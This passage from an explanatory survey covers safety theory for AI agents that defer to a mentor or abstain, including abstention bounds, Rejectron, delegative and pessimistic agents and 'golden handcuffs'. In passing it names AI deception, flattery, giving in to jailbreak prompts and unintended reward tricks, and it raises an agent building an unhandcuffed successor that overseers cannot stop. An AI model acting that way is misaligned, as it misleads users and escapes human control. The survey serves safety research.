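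### Failures that somebody has already measured

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. They searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained a model for about half an hour per attempt. They worked on one fault at a time, with several safety tests at once.

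The best methods significantly reduced the faults, and the improvement carried over to a test that the agents hadn't used, to audits with longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. So the benefits of safety training can extend beyond the cases it used. Using several tests at once may have helped, because a narrow fix is less likely to succeed on all of them.

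However, the similar inputs in this study are different tests for a fault that people have already named and measured. If a model learns to stop deceiving users in one set of conversations and then also stops in another, that is evidence that the training carried over. A developer can't train or check a model this way for a kind of catastrophe that nobody has thought of, because there are no tests for it.

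## Other ways to know when to ask or abstain

A distance check compares the current input with past ones. An agent can instead keep a set of hypotheses about the mentor or the world, and ask for help when the hypotheses make different predictions or when a plausible one predicts catastrophe. This requires no distance measure, but the hypotheses must cover situations the agent has never seen.

### Asking when earlier answers leave doubt

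Suppose the mentor with a braking threshold has braked (0) at distances of 0.12, 0.31 and 0.44 and driven on (1) at 0.58, 0.73 and 0.90. Every threshold between 0.44 and 0.58 fits these answers. All of them imply braking at 0.2 and driving on at 0.8, so the agent acts without asking. At 0.5 the right action depends on the threshold, so the agent asks. If the mentor brakes, the gap shrinks to between 0.50 and 0.58. An agent that asks only between the highest known 0 and the lowest known 1 never makes a mistake.

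*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that this rule also works when an adversary adds any number of inputs to a random stream. The learner can abstain and then sees the right answer, which amounts to asking a mentor. The $n$th random input can have landed in the gap only if it is the highest 0 or the lowest 1 among the first $n$, which has probability at most $2/n$. Over a million random inputs, this adds up to at most about 29 abstentions on average. Injected inputs don't raise this number because they can only narrow the gap.

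But Goel and colleagues count abstentions only on the random inputs. An adversary can aim every injected input at the gap, and the agent then has to abstain or ask every time. That is acceptable if abstaining has no penalty, but a human mentor would have to answer every question.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a stricter framework, in which the learner must say "I don't know" unless it is sure its answer is accurate. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this as putting an infinite cost on errors and a finite cost on abstentions, which suits catastrophes. However, the learner may have to ask many questions before it can be sure. With 1,000 possible thresholds, the adversary in the halving game can force only nine mistakes, but it can force 999 questions on a learner that must never be wrong, by choosing inputs whose answers rule out one threshold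 at a time. With infinitely many possible thresholds, the learner may have to keep asking forever.

### Learning from a few mistakes

Asking whenever in doubt is useless for intervals, so Goel and colleagues also propose a learner that allows a few mistakes. It answers when the nearest known inputs on both sides have the same label, and abstains otherwise. It can make only one mistake per interval, because that mistake reveals where the interval is. But in the earlier example of a single dangerous interval, one mistake is enough to cause the catastrophe.

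The idea extends to any class of finite VC dimension $d$, provided the learner knows the distribution of the random inputs. For each possible answer, the learner calculates how varied the remaining hypotheses would be if that answer were correct. If they would stay varied either way, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more variety, so that a mistake greatly reduces the variety.

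Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the method. For any number $\beta > 0$, their learner makes at most

$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}$$

mistakes and, on average, at most $2T/\beta$ abstentions on random inputs. With $d = 1$ and $\beta = T$, that is 48 mistakes and two abstentions in a million steps.

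The results are much worse when the learner doesn't know the distribution. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that even for some classes of VC dimension 1, the total number of mistakes and unnecessary abstentions must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. They divide the run into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, only one of which contains genuinely random inputs, and the learner can't tell which. What it learns in one block is useless in the next. Over a million steps, its mistakes and unnecessary abstentions add up to several hundred.

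Blanchard and colleagues then worked out the full trade-off for an adversary that fixes its inputs in advance. A learner can keep mistakes to the order of $T^\alpha$ and unnecessary abstentions to the order of $dT^{1-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1, and for some classes no learner can do better. For those classes, the $\alpha = 0$ case means that a learner whose expected number of mistakes goes to zero must abstain on a constant share of the random inputs. If any mistake can be fatal, the learner must therefore ask often.

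All these results assume that some hypothesis in the class gives the right answer every time. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) relaxes this for thresholds, allowing labels that are wrong at random, but the learner must know the distribution. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels and an unknown distribution. Its learner uses pairs of rules that enclose a hypothesis from below and above, such as thresholds of 0.44 and 0.58. Each pair gives an answer only where its two rules agree. The learner follows one pair chosen at random, favouring pairs that have made few mistakes.

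With suitable settings, both the abstentions on random inputs and the mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis grow as $T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 each in a million steps, ignoring factors that depend on the hypothesis class. The result covers some neural networks, but it limits only these extra mistakes, so if the best hypothesis causes a catastrophe, the learner may too.

### Checking a whole batch at once

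Some systems can wait before they answer. A hospital might collect a day's lung scans before its software classifies any of them. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use such a batch to find inputs on which the software shouldn't be trusted. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on labelled examples.
2. Search the hypothesis class for another classifier that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees on many inputs in the batch.
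3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier remains.

This can catch a new disease even if each scan looks fairly normal by itself, because some rival classifier can disagree on many scans in a cluster of odd ones. The method works even for intervals, where a learner fails if it has to decide about arbitrary inputs one at a time.

With $n$ training examples and $n$ inputs in the batch, the error rate on the batch plus the rejection rate on ordinary inputs is at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$. For $d = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$ this is 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, so there could still be 100 wrong answers. The method also works less well when the hypothesis class is slightly wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier errs on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. An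 $\eta$ of 0.01% can therefore lead to a combined rate of around 1%.

### Delegating unless every hypothesis approves

In the work on classification, a hypothesis specifies only the right answer for each input. Bayesian agents instead use hypotheses about how the world works, so they can deal with actions that have lasting effects. They start with a prior, which assigns each hypothesis a probability.

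*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, who serves as the mentor. From time to time, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, favoring more probable ones, and starts following the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, if any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take that action, the agent lets the advisor act instead.

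Suppose a robot wants to take a ramp. Nine of its ten hypotheses imply that the advisor sometimes uses the ramp, but one implies that the advisor never does, so the robot delegates to the advisor. If the advisor takes the ramp, that refutes the tenth hypothesis, and the robot can use the ramp by itself from then on.

The rule is safe because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. The advisor must also have at least a small probability of choosing a best action in every state. This lets the agent learn to do better than the advisor, who may choose badly most of the time. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy.

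This model discounts future rewards by a factor of $\gamma$ per step, so the effective horizon is $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations roughly as $H^{1/4}$. For an effective horizon of a million steps, that would be about 32,000 units of reward and 32 delegations. But the bounds also contain a factor of $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With only 100 hypotheses, the regret bound guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about a trillion steps, even if all other constants are 1.

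### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many hypotheses about the world. Their agent considers the most probable hypotheses that together cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, say 95%, and picks the plan whose worst case under them is best. It defers to a mentor if every plan's worst case is zero reward. It also defers if the mentor seems likely to do much better, judging by a model of the world and a model of the mentor, each drawn at random from its beliefs.

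Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $\mu$ be the true world and $E$ some event. The agent's hypotheses include a twin of $\mu$ that behaves identically until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. The agent can't distinguish the two before $E$ happens, so the twin's probability remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the probability of $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the twin, the worst-case reward for causing $E$ is zero, and the agent chooses something else or defers.

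If $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world, the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is or that it is bad. But if $w(\mu)$ is one in a million and $c_E$ is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to leave out at most a hundred-billionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period when the mentor makes all the decisions, which would lead the agent to assign much more probability to the true world.

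The paper also proves that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its rate of asking goes to zero, but it does not show how quickly. Computing the agent is practical only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers an agent that maximizes expected reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose, like an employee who is paid too much to risk leaving.

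The prior is universal, meaning that it includes every environment a computer program could simulate, including the true one if a program can simulate it. A program of $k$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-k}$, so a 20-bit program starts with about one millionth of the total.

The agent normally follows the plan with the highest expected value, which is an average of future rewards with later ones counting for less. It hands control to a mentor in two situations:

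- **The expected value has fallen to −1 or below.** A mentor acts for that step.
- **A random draw calls for exploration.** At step $t$ this happens with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and a randomly chosen mentor then acts for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

A very small suspicion of disaster is enough for a safety handover. If the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ of getting $-L$ for ever, its expected value is at most

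$$1 - (L+1)\,p,$$

which reaches −1 when $p = 2/(L+1)$. With $L = 1{,}000$, a 0.2% chance is enough.

New events raise this suspicion for the same reason as before. Among the agent's hypotheses is a twin of every environment that gives $-L$ for ever once $E$ happens. Writing the twin takes only as many extra bits as it takes to describe $E$, plus a constant. Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that recognizes $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

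$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the agent's own planning never triggers $E$ before a mentor has done so. If the mentors never cause a given catastrophe, and a short enough program could recognize it, the agent never causes it either. The same applies to unforeseen tricks for getting reward that the designers didn't intend.

One precedent may not be enough to change the agent's behaviour. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required minimum, the theorem guarantees that the agent's planning will not trigger $E$ until mentors have triggered it 36 times.

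The guarantee weakens quickly for events that take more bits to describe, since each additional bit doubles the required $L$. A 20-bit event requires an $L$ of about a million times $2^C$, and a 100-bit event requires about $10^{30}$ times $2^C$. Most catastrophes people worry about would probably take far more than 100 bits to define from an agent's raw observations.

A large $L$ also weakens the performance guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. This improves on Cohen and Hutter's result by giving a rate. But the bound behind this rate includes the term $6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}$. With $L = 1{,}000$, that term alone makes the bound uninformative for runs shorter than about $2 \times 10^{20}$ steps, even though this $L$ covers only events for which $K(E) + C$ is below 10 bits.

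The mentors also take control often at first. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent hands control to them for exploration about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% of the time around the trillionth. It also hands over control for safety, but the expected number of these handovers is bounded however long the agent runs.

An agent that is already trapped, like the robot in the storeroom, has no further regret by this measure, so protection against traps has to come from the theorem about new events.

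Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other problems. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may pass up a beneficial result that no mentor could achieve. It might also build a successor that has no handcuffs and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

### What takes the place of similarity

These agents don't need to measure distances, but each relies on some other assumption that connects new situations with old ones. For thresholds, the assumption is that the mentor switches only once, so the agent can brake at 0.2 because the mentor braked at 0.12 and 0.31. If the mentor actually drives on between 0.20 and 0.25, all the remaining thresholds still agree on braking there, and the agent confidently does the wrong thing. Similarly, everything Kosoy's agent believes about an unvisited state comes from its list of hypotheses.

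With a universal prior, two situations are alike if no short program tells them apart. This can work better than measuring the distance between them. For example, instructions to close a valve before starting a pump look almost the same as instructions to close it afterwards, but a very short program can tell them apart. However, a danger that takes a long description, such as a drug reaction in patients with an obscure combination of genes, may go unnoticed. The length of a description also depends on the programming language. The constant $C$ covers the difference between languages, so choosing a language is a little like choosing an encoding, and a poor choice can make $C$ large.

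Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that Bayesian methods need a prior that contains the true world, or something close to it, and a feasible way to update it. Kosoy's finite list of possible worlds is easy to update but unlikely to contain the true one. The universal prior contains any world a program can express, but it is uncomputable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent doesn't need a model of the world, though its policy class must still contain the mentor's policy.

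The threshold assumption has one clear advantage over local generalization. It concerns only what the mentor does, whereas local generalization limits the harm from a wrong action. The threshold assumption therefore works even for a driver who goes right up to the last safe metre before a cliff, for whom no similarity constant exists.

### Combining disagreement with distance

An agent that has both hypotheses and distances can ask only when both give it a reason to. For thresholds, it can act whenever the earlier answers settle the matter and use the bucket algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell inside the gap. Its mistakes then satisfy the same bound as before, because the inputs in the gap are just a shorter sequence of the kind that algorithm already handles. For a million steps and about 31,600 buckets, the rules compare as follows:

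| Rule | Questions if distances are random | Questions against any adversary | Total extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whenever earlier answers leave doubt | about 29 | up to 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Bucket algorithm | more than 31,000 | at most 158,000 | at most $0.004L$ |
| Bucket algorithm, but only inside the gap | a few dozen | at most 158,000 | at most $0.004L$ |

The combined rule avoids nearly all questions in ordinary conditions, because the policy class is enough to decide most cases. An adversary also can't force a question at every step, because similarity keeps the harm from the remaining mistakes small. Both results require the assumptions about the policy class and about similarity to be true.

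A designer who doubts either assumption can make the agent ask whenever an input fails either check. With a familiarity threshold of 0.01, the agent would ask at 0.22, because the nearest precedent is 0.09 away, and would discover the exception that the threshold hypotheses missed. A car 9.99 metres from the cliff edge might pass the distance check because it has a precedent for driving on at 10 metres. But if the nearest known "stop" is at 9.9 metres, the earlier answers don't settle whether it should stop at 9.99, so the car asks.

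This loses the savings, because the agent again needs precedents wherever it goes. It also helps only if the two checks fail on different inputs. If both rely on features that make ice look like a puddle, the agent may drive onto the ice without asking.
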